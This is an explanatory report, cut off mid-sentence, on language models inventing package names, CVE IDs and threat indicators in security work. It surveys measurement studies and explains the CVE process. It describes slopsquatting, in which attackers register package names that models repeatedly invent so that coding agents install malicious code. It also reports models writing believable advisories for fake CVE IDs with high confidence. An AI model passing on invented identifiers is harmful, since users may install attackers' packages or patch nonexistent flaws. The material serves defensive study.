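# Fabricated identifiers and threat intelligence in AI-generated security work

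## Security identifiers and how language models invent them

A fabricated identifier is a package name, vulnerability number, file hash, network address or similar label, produced by a language model, that refers to nothing real or to something other than what the text describes. Such labels turn up in AI-written code, vulnerability reports and incident summaries. They differ from most factual errors in a chatbot's answer because computers act on them. For example, a wrong name in an install command can put a stranger's program on the reader's computer. An agent, meaning a language model that runs commands and uses tools itself, can write the install command and then run it, sometimes without a person checking it first.

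### What the identifiers set off

Programmers build most software partly from other people's code, which they download from package registries. These are public collections of software, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. One command installs a package by name, so `pip install requests` installs whatever PyPI holds under "requests".

The CVE ID is the standard label for a vulnerability, a weakness in software that attackers can exploit. It has the form CVE-year-number and refers to a CVE record, a database entry that names the affected product and describes the flaw. For example, CVE-2021-44228 is the flaw in the Java library Log4j known as Log4Shell. When a CVE ID matches software that an organisation runs, the organisation's systems typically open a ticket for someone to patch it. An advisory is a text, often from the software's maker, that describes a vulnerability, the versions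 it affects and the fix.

An indicator of compromise (IoC) is a hash (a fixed-length fingerprint of a file), a domain, an IP address or another trace that defenders take as a sign of an intrusion. Firewalls and antivirus tools load lists of IoCs and block or raise an alarm on anything that matches. A wrong IP address can therefore cut off a harmless service, while a wrong hash will usually match no file and leave defenders wrongly thinking they have covered a threat.

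MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour that gives each technique an ID. T1556.004 stands for tampering with the way network devices check logins, while T1566.004, which differs by one digit, stands for phishing by telephone. Analysts put these IDs on incident reports and detection rules, and compare them with the known habits of hacking groups when they try to attribute an attack.

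### The route of a CVE record

A request for a CVE ID starts with a reporter who has found a flaw, or believes they have. The report may include a proof of concept (PoC), which is code or input that should trigger the flaw and so show it is real. The reporter sends the report to a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign CVE IDs and publish CVE records. runZero's *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management* (2026) puts the number of CNAs at several hundred, from software vendors to national response teams and volunteer researchers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA whose remit fits best, often the product's supplier, gets the first chance to assign an ID. If the supplier is not a CNA, MITRE can act as a "CNA of last resort" and take requests from the public. MITRE asks the requester for the vendor,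 product, version, type of problem, a description and a reference. The requester must also state a good-faith belief that the vulnerability is unique and valid.

The CNA then decides whether there is a vulnerability. It needs "reasonable evidence" and judges for itself what is reasonable. If it cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should assign the ID anyway, so that people have a common name for the issue while they discuss it. A CNA that is not the supplier should try to notify the supplier, but a CNA of last resort may skip this for suppliers outside the programme. MITRE assesses the evidence "to the extent practical", and finds that suppliers and others dispute records more often after publication than before. If IDs required proof, defenders would have no name for flaws that attackers already use. But the low standard of evidence also gives a well-written report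 of a nonexistent vulnerability a fair chance of getting an ID. MITRE blames expanded AI capabilities for much of the trouble that producers and users of vulnerability data have had in 2026.

Once the CNA publishes the record, it appears on the CVE List. The record must name at least one product, give the type or cause of the flaw if the CNA can determine it, and cite at least one public reference other than itself. The CVE Program allows that reference to come from the reporter. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then republishes the record and feeds it to scanners worldwide.

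Enrichment means adding severity scores, affected products and weakness types to a CVE record after publication. NIST, the US standards institute that runs the NVD, does this work, as does CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA does it as an Authorized Data Publisher, an organisation that may add data to records published by others. The most important addition in practice is the CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10 that many organisations use to decide what to patch first.

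Rising volume has reduced this enrichment. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026), and *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's disclosures had passed 100,000 by 18 November. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has listed every CVE but prioritised three groups for enrichment (The Hacker News, 2026): flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the CNA had supplied one. Many other records therefore contain little beyond what the CNA wrote or passed on from the reporter, unless CISA has added to them.

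A scanner compares the records with a list of the software that an organisation has. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts* describes one such tool for code repositories. Dependabot raises an alert when a new vulnerability enters GitHub's advisory database and a project depends on the affected package, but only if GitHub has reviewed the advisory. A user can assign the alert to an AI agent, which opens a draft fix. GitHub's *Dependabot security updates* explains that Dependabot can also propose an update itself, to the lowest version that includes the patch.

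The route ends in a ticket, often with a deadline. CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies in June to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and defer the rest. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* reports a three-day limit for the worst cases, which are flaws on exposed systems that attackers already exploit, can exploit automatically, and can use to take full control. A fabricated flaw should not meet that test unless someone also fabricates claims of exploitation, but it can still take up the time of whoever has to separate it from the urgent ones.

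The CNA therefore decides early whether a flaw exists. NVD does not revisit that decision during enrichment, since its *Vulnerability Status* leaves the rejection of records to the CVE Program. A CNA can later reject a record if it finds there was no vulnerability, but scanners and tickets may already contain copies by then.

### From a package name to running code

Packages have no comparable gatekeeper. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*). The package manager, the program behind `pip install` or `npm install`, looks up the name in the registry, picks a version (normally the newest that fits), downloads the files, and does the same for every package that the first one depends on. The package manager cannot check whether this is the package the user intended. Code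 from the package can run during installation, because npm packages may carry install scripts, which some settings block, and a Python package in source form runs build code on the user's machine. Otherwise it runs when a program imports the package.

A package hallucination is a model's reference to a package that is not in the registry when the model names it. In Python, the name in an import statement can differ from the name of the package. For example, `import yaml` is correct code for using the PyYAML package. In an earlier version of the study, Churilov mistakenly counted 26 correct import names of this kind as inventions of all five models tested. An import name becomes dangerous only when somebody uses it in an install command, because the package manager then fetches whatever the registry holds under that exact name.

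### Why a model invents identifiers

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, given the text so far, and it produces identifiers the same way. If an identifier often appeared beside the right subject in the training data, as CVE-2021-44228 did with Log4j, the model will usually reproduce it correctly. If not, the model has still learned the format and may fill the gap with an invented identifier that looks real. A lookup happens only if the developer has given the model a search tool or added a check on its output.

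CVE numbers are easy to invent because the digits after the year have no meaning, so almost any four or five look right. For *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) used a Python script to generate random numbers in the CVE format and kept a hundred that they could not find in the NVD, including CVE-2016-13580. ChatGPT flagged none of them as fake and wrote a believable advisory for nearly every one. The CVE Program reserves the prefix CVE-1900- for examples and tests so that nobody mistakes a made-up number for a real one, but a fake with an ordinary year has no such marker.

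Package names are easy to invent for nearly the opposite reason. They have meaning, and programmers habitually combine them. The real package Flask-SQLAlchemy joins the web framework Flask to the database library SQLAlchemy. Suppose a user asks for code that serves tables from the data library Polars through the web framework FastAPI. Following the same pattern, a model could write `pip install fastapi-polars`, inventing a name by joining two real ones. A reader can't tell from the name whether the package exists, and if it doesn't, anyone may register it at any time.

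The usual remedy is grounding, which means making a model take an identifier from a retrieved authoritative record instead of producing it from memory. A grounded model can still copy an identifier from the wrong record, and the record itself can be false.

### Three failures

An existence check tests only whether an identifier is in the authoritative registry or database. It takes little computation and is easy to automate, and it catches one failure out of three.

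| Failure | Example | Does an existence check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent identifier | A CVE ID that no CNA has assigned, or a package name that nobody has registered | Yes, until someone assigns or registers it |
| Real identifier attached to the wrong thing | A genuine CVE ID above the description of a different flaw | No |
| Official identifier for a nonexistent thing | A published CVE record for a flaw that the software does not have | No |

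Even checking whether an identifier exists requires care. The NVD leaves out CVE IDs that a CNA has reserved but not yet published, and MITRE's *Contacting the CVE Program* mentions IDs that appear in public advisories before their records do, so an ID without a record can still refer to a real vulnerability. Rejected records stay in the database, so a check that only looks for a record will accept an ID that the CVE Program has said not to use. For package names, Churilov's check was presumably more thorough than many automated ones. It counted a name as absent only if two separate lookups both failed to find it, in two rounds at least twelve hours apart, and treated timeouts and server errors as "unknown".

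To catch a real identifier used in the wrong place, someone has to read its record and compare it with the claim. Abdullah and colleagues found that ChatGPT mostly described unrelated flaws when given genuine CVE IDs, and sometimes returned the wrong ID when given genuine advisories. An invented CVE ID can also happen to belong to another vulnerability, which becomes more likely as CNAs use more numbers in a year. Most IP addresses that a model could invent already belong to someone, and a lookup would confirm only that.

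An official identifier for a nonexistent flaw is the hardest kind of fabrication to detect by checking records, because the record is genuine and matches the claim. The fabricated SQLite vulnerabilities of July 2026 are the main example. Only reading the software's code or running the proof of concept against it can show that the flaw is not there.

### Accident, deceit and squatting

In the simplest case, a model invents an identifier and a user passes it on in good faith. Someone may also deliberately submit invented material to a CNA, a maintainer or a bounty programme, for money, for credit or to waste the recipient's time. The recipient can rarely tell from the text alone whether the sender knew the material was invented.

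Slopsquatting is the registration of a package under a name that language models tend to invent, so that people who follow a model's suggestion install it. The attacker has no contact with the user or the model's developer. In the attack Churilov describes, the attacker questions one or more models, collects the package names that don't exist, and publishes malicious packages under them. Later, a developer asks a similar question, the model produces the same name, and the package manager installs the attacker's code. Registration is free, and Churilov puts the cost of model usage for a large sweep of names at about $1,160. The attack works only if models invent the same name repeatedly.

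Two older attacks, typosquatting and dependency confusion, also plant packages under names that a victim will request, but the names come from other sources. In typosquatting, the attacker registers a name one or two characters away from a popular package's name and waits for someone to mistype it. In dependency confusion, which Alex Birsan disclosed in 2021, the attacker learns the name of a company's internal package and registers it on the public registry. A package manager that checks both the public and private registries may then fetch the public copy. A filter for near-misspellings of popular package names will stop much typosquatting, but it probably won't stop a name like `fastapi-polars`.

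CVE IDs are hard to squat on because the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), not the requester, picks the number. Domains are easier to squat on, because if a model invents a malicious domain for an incident report, anyone can register it afterwards.

### Kinds of evidence

Most of the numbers on fabricated identifiers come from controlled measurements, in which researchers give models a fixed set of prompts and check every identifier in the answers. Churilov, for example, found that 3.6 to 5.0% of package mentions were fabricated across five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Such rates allow comparison between models, but they apply to the prompts tested and do not show whether anyone would have installed the packages. Attack experiments let an agent act on a planted or predictable name to show what can happen in a given set-up.

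Field observation uses registry data to find who registered invented names and how often those names were downloaded, though download counts include mirrors and security scanners as well as people. A case report can follow a single false item through real databases in detail, but it cannot show how common such items are. Maintainers and bounty programmes can count the bad reports they receive, but they often have to guess whether a model wrote a given report. Tests of defences need to measure both the share of invented identifiers that a method stops and the share of genuine ones that it blocks by mistake, because a filter that rejected everything would score perfectly on the first measure.

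## Controlled measurements of invented package names

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured how often 16 language models name packages that do not exist. They presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, and later studies have reused its prompts and much of its method. Three models were commercial ones from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo), and the other 13 were open models that anyone can download and run, such as CodeLlama, DeepSeek Coder and Mistral.

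### The 2024 baseline

Half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow. For the other half, the researchers had the model Llama 2 turn the description of each of the most downloaded packages on PyPI and npm into a coding task. They collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript.

Code normally shows import names, not package names, and install commands appeared in only 7% of the output. The researchers therefore also asked each model which packages its code needed and which packages would help with the original task. Most of the names they counted came from the lists that the models wrote in response. For GPT-4 Turbo in Python, install commands supplied fewer than 2% of the names. The researchers compared every name with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

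The models that Spracklen and colleagues tested named 2.23 million packages, and 19.7% of these were not on the lists of registered packages. The models invented 205,474 distinct names. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, with 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript, and CodeLlama 7B had the highest, with 26.12% and 35.71%. The researchers call their rates lower bounds because somebody may already have registered some of the invented names, which would then have counted as real.

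Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, had a large effect at the top of its range. GPT-3.5 invented 31.8% of its package names at the maximum temperature, compared with 5.76% in the main Python test. All 16 models also did worse on questions and packages that had become popular in the previous year.

### Repeated names and near misses

Because slopsquatting depends on a model repeating the same invented name, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each prompt ten more times. The same name appeared all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never reappeared for 39%. An attacker can therefore find the invented names that a model repeats by running the same prompt a few times.

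The 43% figure may be too high for ordinary use. The researchers requested package lists in the main experiment at a temperature of 0.01, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. If they used the same setting for the repeats, users at normal temperatures would see more variation.

The team also measured how close the invented Python names were to real ones, using edit distance, which counts the characters one must add, delete or replace to turn one name into another. For example, `reqests` is one edit from `requests`. Of 76,489 invented names, 13.4% were one or two edits from a real package, 37.9% were three to five, and 48.6% were six or more. Most invented names are therefore not misspellings that a typosquatting filter would catch.

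Two other possible sources accounted for few of the invented Python names. Just 0.17% matched packages since removed from PyPI, and 8.7% were real package names from the wrong registry, npm.

Different models seldom invented the same name. Of the distinct names, 81% appeared in only one model's output, even though the sample included several versions of GPT, CodeLlama and DeepSeek.

### The same prompts in 2026

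Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers, one per prompt and model. Churilov took package names from the install commands and import statements in the answers instead of asking the models for lists. In version 4 of the paper, from November 2026, Churilov uses the two rounds of live registry checks described earlier and counts a name as invented if it was unregistered when the model wrote it, even if somebody registered it a month later.

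The results use two rates. The mention-level rate is the share of all package mentions that are invented. The generation-level rate is the share of all answers that contain at least one invented name. The last column of the table below divides the generation-level rate by the share of prompts the model did not refuse.

| Model | Invented, per mention | Answers with an invented name | Refusals | Same, without refusals |
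|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks last by mention-level rate and first by generation-level rate. It refused almost a third of the prompts. Refusals name no packages, so they don't affect the mention-level rate, but the generation-level rate counts them as answers without an invented package. When refusals are excluded, GPT-5.4-mini ranks in the middle by generation-level rate. This is still better than its mention-level rate suggests because it names fewer packages per usable answer, about 0.7 compared with roughly 1.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

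"Refusal" here means any answer without usable code, including "none". Spracklen and colleagues had told their models to reply "None" when a question needed no code. If Churilov kept that instruction, some refusals were correct answers.

The mention-level rate is the one to compare with 2024. The generation-level rate is closer to how often a single request goes wrong, which is what a user wants to know, but a model can improve it by answering less.

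### Has anything improved since 2024?

Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are at the level of the best commercial models of 2024, and that the gap between open and commercial models has closed at the frontier. For the first conclusion, Churilov compares Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of invented package names, 3.63%, with GPT-4 Turbo's, 3.59%. The GPT-4 Turbo figure covers only Python, but the model's rate across both languages was about 3.8%, so the first conclusion still holds.

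The share of package names that were invented fell between 2024 and 2026 in JavaScript, but there is no sign of improvement in Python. In JavaScript, the range went from 4.00–8.65% for the three commercial models of 2024 to 1.67–2.93% for the five models of 2026. In Python, it was 3.59–5.76% in 2024 and 4.38–5.95% in 2026. All five 2026 models had a higher rate in Python than in JavaScript, whereas in 2024 the average rate was higher in JavaScript.

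Churilov suggests that Python's naming is harder to learn because package names mix several styles and often differ from import names. But some of the reversal probably comes from the change of method. Spracklen's team asked for useful packages even when a question needed none, and told the model to begin its reply with a package name. Many JavaScript questions on Stack Overflow are about the browser itself, and a model that has to name a package for one may well make it up. On the synthetic prompts, which start from real packages, GPT-4 Turbo already invented package names more often in Python (3.29%) than in JavaScript (2.57%) in 2024.

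In the 2026 results, Churilov's models did worse on prompts that were recent in 2023 than on older ones, with 5.44% against 4.79% for synthetic prompts and 3.10% against 2.28% for Stack Overflow questions. The models had presumably seen plenty of text from 2023, which casts some doubt on the idea that they struggle with recent topics because their training data ended too early. Perhaps less has been written about the newer packages.

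The gap between open and commercial models has closed, but not for small models. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, tested eight open models with one to eight billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card. When asked for lists of packages in four languages, the models invented between 16.1% (Mistral 7B) and 47.9% (Qwen 2.5 1.5B) of the names. Within each of three model families, the larger version's rate of invented names was 18 to 20 percentage points lower than the smaller version's. Size and capability now seem to matter more than whether a model is open, although Churilov tested only one open model, and DeepSeek's service may have switched to a different model during or shortly after the test.

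### Names that every model invents

Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. They make up under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but about 42% of all mentions of such names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of every model in the study. Not all of them are available, though. For example, four of the npm names use a prefix under which only the Ember project can publish.

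Just over half of the shared names are one edit away from a registered package. Spracklen's team found that only 13.4% of all invented names were within two edits of one, so names that more than one model invents seem to be closer to real ones. The comparison is rough because the registries have grown, which makes any string more likely to be close to a registered name. A typosquatting filter may still work better on the shared names than on invented names in general.

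On average, two models shared about 22% of all the package names they invented between them. The highest overlap was 34%, between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini.

The first of Churilov's two explanations for shared inventions is shared training text. If tutorials refer to a package by its import name or a nickname, every company that trains on those tutorials gets the same wrong name. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of confusion with an import name: a model asked to install Protocol Buffers may write `google-protobuf`, because Python code imports `google.protobuf`, but the PyPI package is called `protobuf`.

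The second explanation is that models apply a naming convention too broadly. The JavaScript framework Ember has modules with names such as `@ember/service`, which look exactly like npm package names, but the modules exist only inside Ember's main package. A model that has learned the convention will try to install them as separate packages.

Churilov has not tested either explanation, and both could contribute. Under either one, the cause lies outside any one company, so a fix by one company would not stop other companies' models from inventing the same names.

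### What the corrections teach

Three figures from earlier versions of Churilov's paper have circulated widely, and version 4 replaces all of them.

| Quantity | Versions 1–3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented share of package mentions | 4.62–6.10% | 3.63–5.02% |
| Names invented by all five models | 127 | 104 |
| Shared names that an outsider could register | 53 | No new estimate |

The figure of 53 combined 41 names on PyPI with 12 on npm. PyPI's security team had supplied the 41 as a total without identifying the names, so when the list of shared names changed, no one could tell how many of the 41 were still on it. The 12 npm names remain. The figure of 127 had a further problem, because even the old method gave 139 names when applied to the stored data.

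Rates fell by about a fifth for every model. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the number of invented mentions dropped from 1,394 to 1,098, and the reasons are instructive:

- 189 were correct import names of real packages, like `yaml` for PyYAML.
- 51 belonged to packages that already existed when the model named them. The earlier versions had used a saved list of packages, and any package newer than the list looked invented.
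- 44 were names that no registry accepts, for example because they contain a space. They are errors, but nobody can squat on them.
- The other 12 were 11 names that the live checks could not settle and one variant spelling of a real package.

Import names that differ from package names accounted for the largest correction for all five models. They probably still inflate the Python rates somewhat, because Churilov's table for matching modules to packages covers only about 1,157 common names. JavaScript has little of this problem because its import statements normally use the package's own name.

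Djire and colleagues found a similar problem with standard-library modules such as `os` and `json`, which come with Python and so do not appear on PyPI. Counting them as inventions raised the Python rate from 24.7% to 32.3% under default settings, and by up to 9.4 percentage points under other settings. Churilov found no such names among the candidates, perhaps because a model is more likely to include `json` when asked for a list of packages. Spracklen's team did ask for lists, so their rates may contain some of this error, which would weaken their claim that the rates are a lower bound.

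These errors are as large as many of the differences researchers want to measure. Rates of 5% in one study and 4% in another may differ only because the studies extracted the names differently.

### From a rate to a project

If a model invents 4% of its package mentions, and the mentions are independent, a project with 20 mentions has about a 56% chance of containing at least one invented name (1 − 0.96²⁰). At the lowest and highest rates in Churilov's study, the chance would be 52% and 64%.

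Mentions of packages within a project are not independent. The same package often comes up several times, so 20 mentions may involve only eight packages, and a model that has used a wrong name once tends to repeat it. The rate of invented names also varies between projects. It may be near zero in a project that uses only famous packages and much higher in one from an obscure field.

These differences can change the answer a great deal. If a tenth of projects have a rate of 40% and the rest have a rate of zero, the average is still 4%, but only about 10% of projects contain an invented name, and those contain eight on average. More generally, if the rate varies between projects and averages 4%, the share of projects affected is below 56%.

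There is some evidence that invented names cluster. In most of the tests by Djire and colleagues, the invented share of all names was higher than the average share per prompt, which means that prompts with longer package lists also tended to have a higher share of invented names. The largest gap was for Qwen 2.5 1.5B in Rust, with 63.1% against 39.8%. Such gaps are partly due to the researchers counting an empty answer as a prompt with no invented names, which lowers the per-prompt average.

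The 56% is therefore best read as a rough ceiling for a project with 20 mentions and an average rate of 4%. It still shows that package names are worth checking even when the rate per mention is small.

### Prompts that invite an invention

The prompts described so far were ordinary questions. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) wrote 300 Python requests, ranging from routine tasks to bait, and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that people can run on their own machines. Some bait prompts named packages that do not exist, and others asked, for example, for the newest and most capable library for a job. The failure rate ranged from 0 to 10% among groups of routine prompts and from 40 to 73% among groups of bait prompts.

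These figures are not comparable with those above. They count a prompt as a failure only if the answer still contained a suspicious package after one retry, so some first attempts were worse than the rate suggests. The groups were also small, with 5 to 30 prompts each. In a group of five, one prompt changes the rate by 20 percentage points.

The study also defines an invention more loosely. Its detector flagged 179 package mentions, and half of the flagged names were on PyPI. Raj and Sahu treat these as squatted or low-quality lookalikes. However, 36 of the flags were for `pil`, and `import PIL` is the correct way to import the image package Pillow. `pil` and five similar import names of real packages, such as `skimage` for scikit-image, account for 54 of the 179 flags. The published counts do not separate import statements, where such names are correct, from install commands. The true rate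 of invention is probably lower than the headline figures, but the difference between routine and bait prompts is large enough that it would likely remain after a recount.

Extraction errors had an even larger effect earlier in the project. The first version of the system failed on 79% of prompts, partly because it mistook words like "as" and "python" for package names. After the team repaired the extraction and added a table of import names, the system failed on 30% of an overlapping set of prompts.

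In ten prompts that named a fake package outright, the model used the fake name once, switched to a similar suspicious name three times, and otherwise chose real packages. Djire and colleagues found a much stronger effect when they planted fake names in requests for package lists. Rates rose by up to 45 percentage points, and in Ruby they reached 81 to 95%. Writing working code may make a model more likely to use packages it knows, but the two studies also used different models.

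Raj and Sahu also gave the 85 failed prompts to Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from the same family, and it failed on 71 of them. They attribute this to shared training, which may be right. But at least three of the shared names they list appear in their own bait prompts, so the models may have copied those names from the prompts.

Fuzzing provokes inventions more systematically, using a program that generates many varied inputs and records which ones cause a failure. In *HFuzzer*, Zhao (2025) applied this to package names by building coding tasks around phrases. Zhao found that GPT-4o invents packages when it helps to set up a programming environment as well as when it writes code. According to *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), HFuzzer triggered more distinct inventions than an earlier fuzzing method. Fuzzing is good for finding names that an attacker might use, but it cannot show how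 often an ordinary user would encounter an invented name, because it searches for failures.

Importing Phantoms, a 2025 paper by Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, compared how often models invent package names in Python, JavaScript and Rust. According to Djire and colleagues, its main result is that the rate depends on the language, the size of the model and how specific the prompt is. Churilov describes the paper's rates as comparable with the 2026 rates.

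### What the experiments leave out

The most important omission is agents that can look names up. Churilov's models and the small open ones answered from memory. An agent can search the registry first, or run the install command, see that it fails and try something else. This should remove many names that nobody has registered, but not those that an attacker has already registered. Agents also install more packages with less supervision, so they could make more wrong installations overall even with a lower error rate per mention. Churilov leaves agents out of scope and notes that retrieval could eliminate invented names.

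The five-model comparison does not cover models released after March 2026 or every setting of the models it includes. GPT-5.4-mini ran with minimal reasoning effort to save money, and the two Claude models ran without extended thinking, a mode in which the model works through a problem before it answers. More reasoning might help a model notice a doubtful name, but these data cannot show whether it does. The similarity between 2024 and 2026 is also weak evidence about the next models, since it rests on two points in time and two methods of extraction.

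Spracklen's team released the prompts in January 2025, so the newer models may also have trained on them, which would make the measured rates too low. The prompts don't cover packages that appeared after 2023, which a model would know least about. Each prompt is a single question that includes no existing project, while a programmer's assistant can often see which packages a project already uses. Churilov also counted only `pip install` and `npm install` commands and import statements, which misses names in requirements files and in commands for other package managers.

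Finally, Churilov collected one answer per prompt, so the study cannot show how reliably a 2026 model repeats an invented name. The 43% figure comes from four models from 2023 and early 2024. For slopsquatting, the missing data on repetition in newer models matters more than the exact rate of invention.

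## Controlled tests with CVE numbers, advisories and threat intelligence

Reading an invented advisory produces no error, unlike trying to install an invented package whose name nobody has registered. A reader who does not look the advisory up can only judge whether it seems right.

### Advisories written from memory

Abdullah and colleagues tested how well that judgement works. They took 100 real CVE IDs at random from GitHub's advisory database and added the 100 invented ones described earlier. Between April and June 2024, they entered each ID into ChatGPT and asked for a title, the affected product and versions, a severity level, a weakness type, a publication date and a description. They told ChatGPT to return only these fields, which left little room for an answer like "I don't know this number", and gave it no database to consult.

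One person then rated every advisory as "reliable" or "unreliable". "Reliable" meant only that someone might believe the advisory. An advisory was "unreliable" if it was visibly inconsistent, for example if its publication year did not match the year in the CVE ID. The rater marked 96% of the advisories for real IDs and 97% of those for invented IDs as reliable.

The rater also compared the 100 advisories for real IDs with the originals. Ninety-five were totally different, three quite different and two somewhat different. ChatGPT had made up nearly all the content whether the ID was real or not, which explains why the two groups looked equally credible. Because the researchers chose the real IDs at random, most of them probably belong to obscure flaws. ChatGPT would presumably have done better on famous flaws such as Log4Shell.

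ChatGPT also flagged none of the invented IDs when the researchers asked whether they were real. The paper gives no results for the same question about real IDs, so a model that calls every ID real would get the same score.

The researchers then gave ChatGPT the 100 real advisories and asked for the CVE ID of each. It returned the right ID for 94 and a wrong one for six, which is surprisingly good given that it could describe almost none of the same flaws from their IDs. Getting from a description to an ID may be easier than the reverse. But the advisory records contained the CVE ID, and the paper does not mention removing it, so ChatGPT may only have had to copy it.

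When ChatGPT was given its own advisories, it returned the original ID for only one of the 100 based on real IDs. For ten of the 100 based on invented IDs, it returned an ID that exists in the database. Checking whether each ID exists would therefore have caught 90 of those 100 answers but missed the ten that attached real CVE IDs to flaws ChatGPT had made up.

The fields in a model-written record can also contradict each other. A CVSS score is calculated with a fixed formula from a CVSS vector, a short string of ratings for properties such as whether an attack works over a network. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) compared the scores and vectors written by a model with no extra training. The score matched the vector in only 3.4% of cases, and the severity label matched the score in 37%. Recalculating the score from the vector makes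 the two consistent, but doesn't necessarily make the score more accurate. The recalculated scores were off by 2.08 points on average, compared with 1.58 for the scores the model wrote.

### Newer models and web search

No one appears to have repeated the test with invented CVE IDs on models from 2026 and published the results. The biggest change since 2024 is that the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps can now search the web before they answer. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests whether models will explain concepts that do not exist, notes that search often helps these apps decline, probably because it finds no matches. The paper does not measure how often this happens, and it covers general concepts rather than CVE IDs. The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to an assistant with search, but they may still apply to a model that a company runs without it.

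A made-up CVE ID is harder to identify than a made-up concept, because an ID that doesn't appear in a search may still be reserved for a real flaw. A search can also turn up a page that repeats the made-up ID, or even an official record for a nonexistent flaw, as happened with SQLite in July 2026.

*AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey, argues that existing benchmarks give models credit for appearing correct, and proposes a new one. The proposed benchmark would mix sound vulnerability reports with fluent model-written ones that cite nonexistent CVEs or describe made-up code paths. Systems would have to identify the bad reports, find the unsupported claim in each and rank the reports for human review.

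### With and without the source

A model's error rate on identifiers depends heavily on whether the text it receives contains the answer. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) measured the difference. Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave. The study tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 reports about campaigns by 86 hacking groups between 2008 and 2020.

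In the extraction task, a model read a whole report and listed the group, the campaign's start, the CVE IDs of the exploited flaws and how the attackers got in. In the memory task, it received only a group's name and description and had to supply details such as the group's country and the CVEs it had exploited.

| CVE IDs | Precision (share of the model's answers that were right) | Recall (share of the right answers that the model gave) |
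|---|---|---|
| Extracted from a report | 67–72% | 87–90% |
| From memory | 10–21% | 6–17% |

The memory figures may slightly overstate errors, because a CVE that a group exploited after 2020 would count as an error. The results don't distinguish nonexistent CVE IDs from real ones that the group never exploited.

Mezzi and colleagues attribute extraction errors to the reports. A report on one attack often mentions other groups and earlier campaigns, so a model can easily copy a CVE ID that had no part in that attack. Longer reports make such errors more likely. Earlier studies had reported precision of 83 to 89% on inputs of about 20 to 100 words, while the reports in this study averaged 3,009 words.

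Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the precision of CVE extraction to between 74 and 79%. The paper concludes overall that examples and fine-tuning (further training on sample answers) help little. That is true of most of the other details but too pessimistic for CVE numbers.

To measure consistency, the researchers asked each question ten times with the settings that should make a model's answers most repeatable. For extraction, the range they calculated for each score was at most two percentage points wide. For the memory task it reached six points, with Gemini's recall of CVE IDs between 19 and 25%. The paper warns that someone could ask twice and patch two different CVEs. These ranges do not show how often a model's answers changed in that way, because they describe average scores. A model could name different CVEs each time and still get the same score.

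The calibration results are more worrying. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The researchers calculated GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to each piece of its answer, which were not available for the other two models. They measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). The gap was 0.28 for CVE IDs extracted from reports. For CVE IDs recalled from memory, it rose from 0.15 to 0.91 after fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model found none of the right CVEs but was almost certain of its answers. Fine-tuning may have taught it the format of an answer but not the facts. An automated system that accepted only high-confidence answers would have let these errors through.

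### Indicators of compromise

An analyst who writes up an attack usually starts from published articles. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *CyberThreat-Eval*, built a benchmark from this work at a large technology company. Most of the team work at Microsoft. The benchmark covers three stages:

- **Triage:** deciding which of 488 articles deserve attention, and how urgently.
- **Search:** finding further sources on an incident, starting from 55 articles.
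- **Drafting:** extracting indicators of compromise (1,310 in the benchmark) and ATT&CK techniques (1,565), and explaining for 412 articles who was behind the attack and how it happened.

The team tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, and versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini that they had fine-tuned on security data. In triage, the models accepted at least 91% of the articles that experts had accepted, but only 27 to 40% of the articles they let through were worth accepting. They matched the experts' priority score 55 to 60% of the time. The scores for extracting identifiers varied much more:

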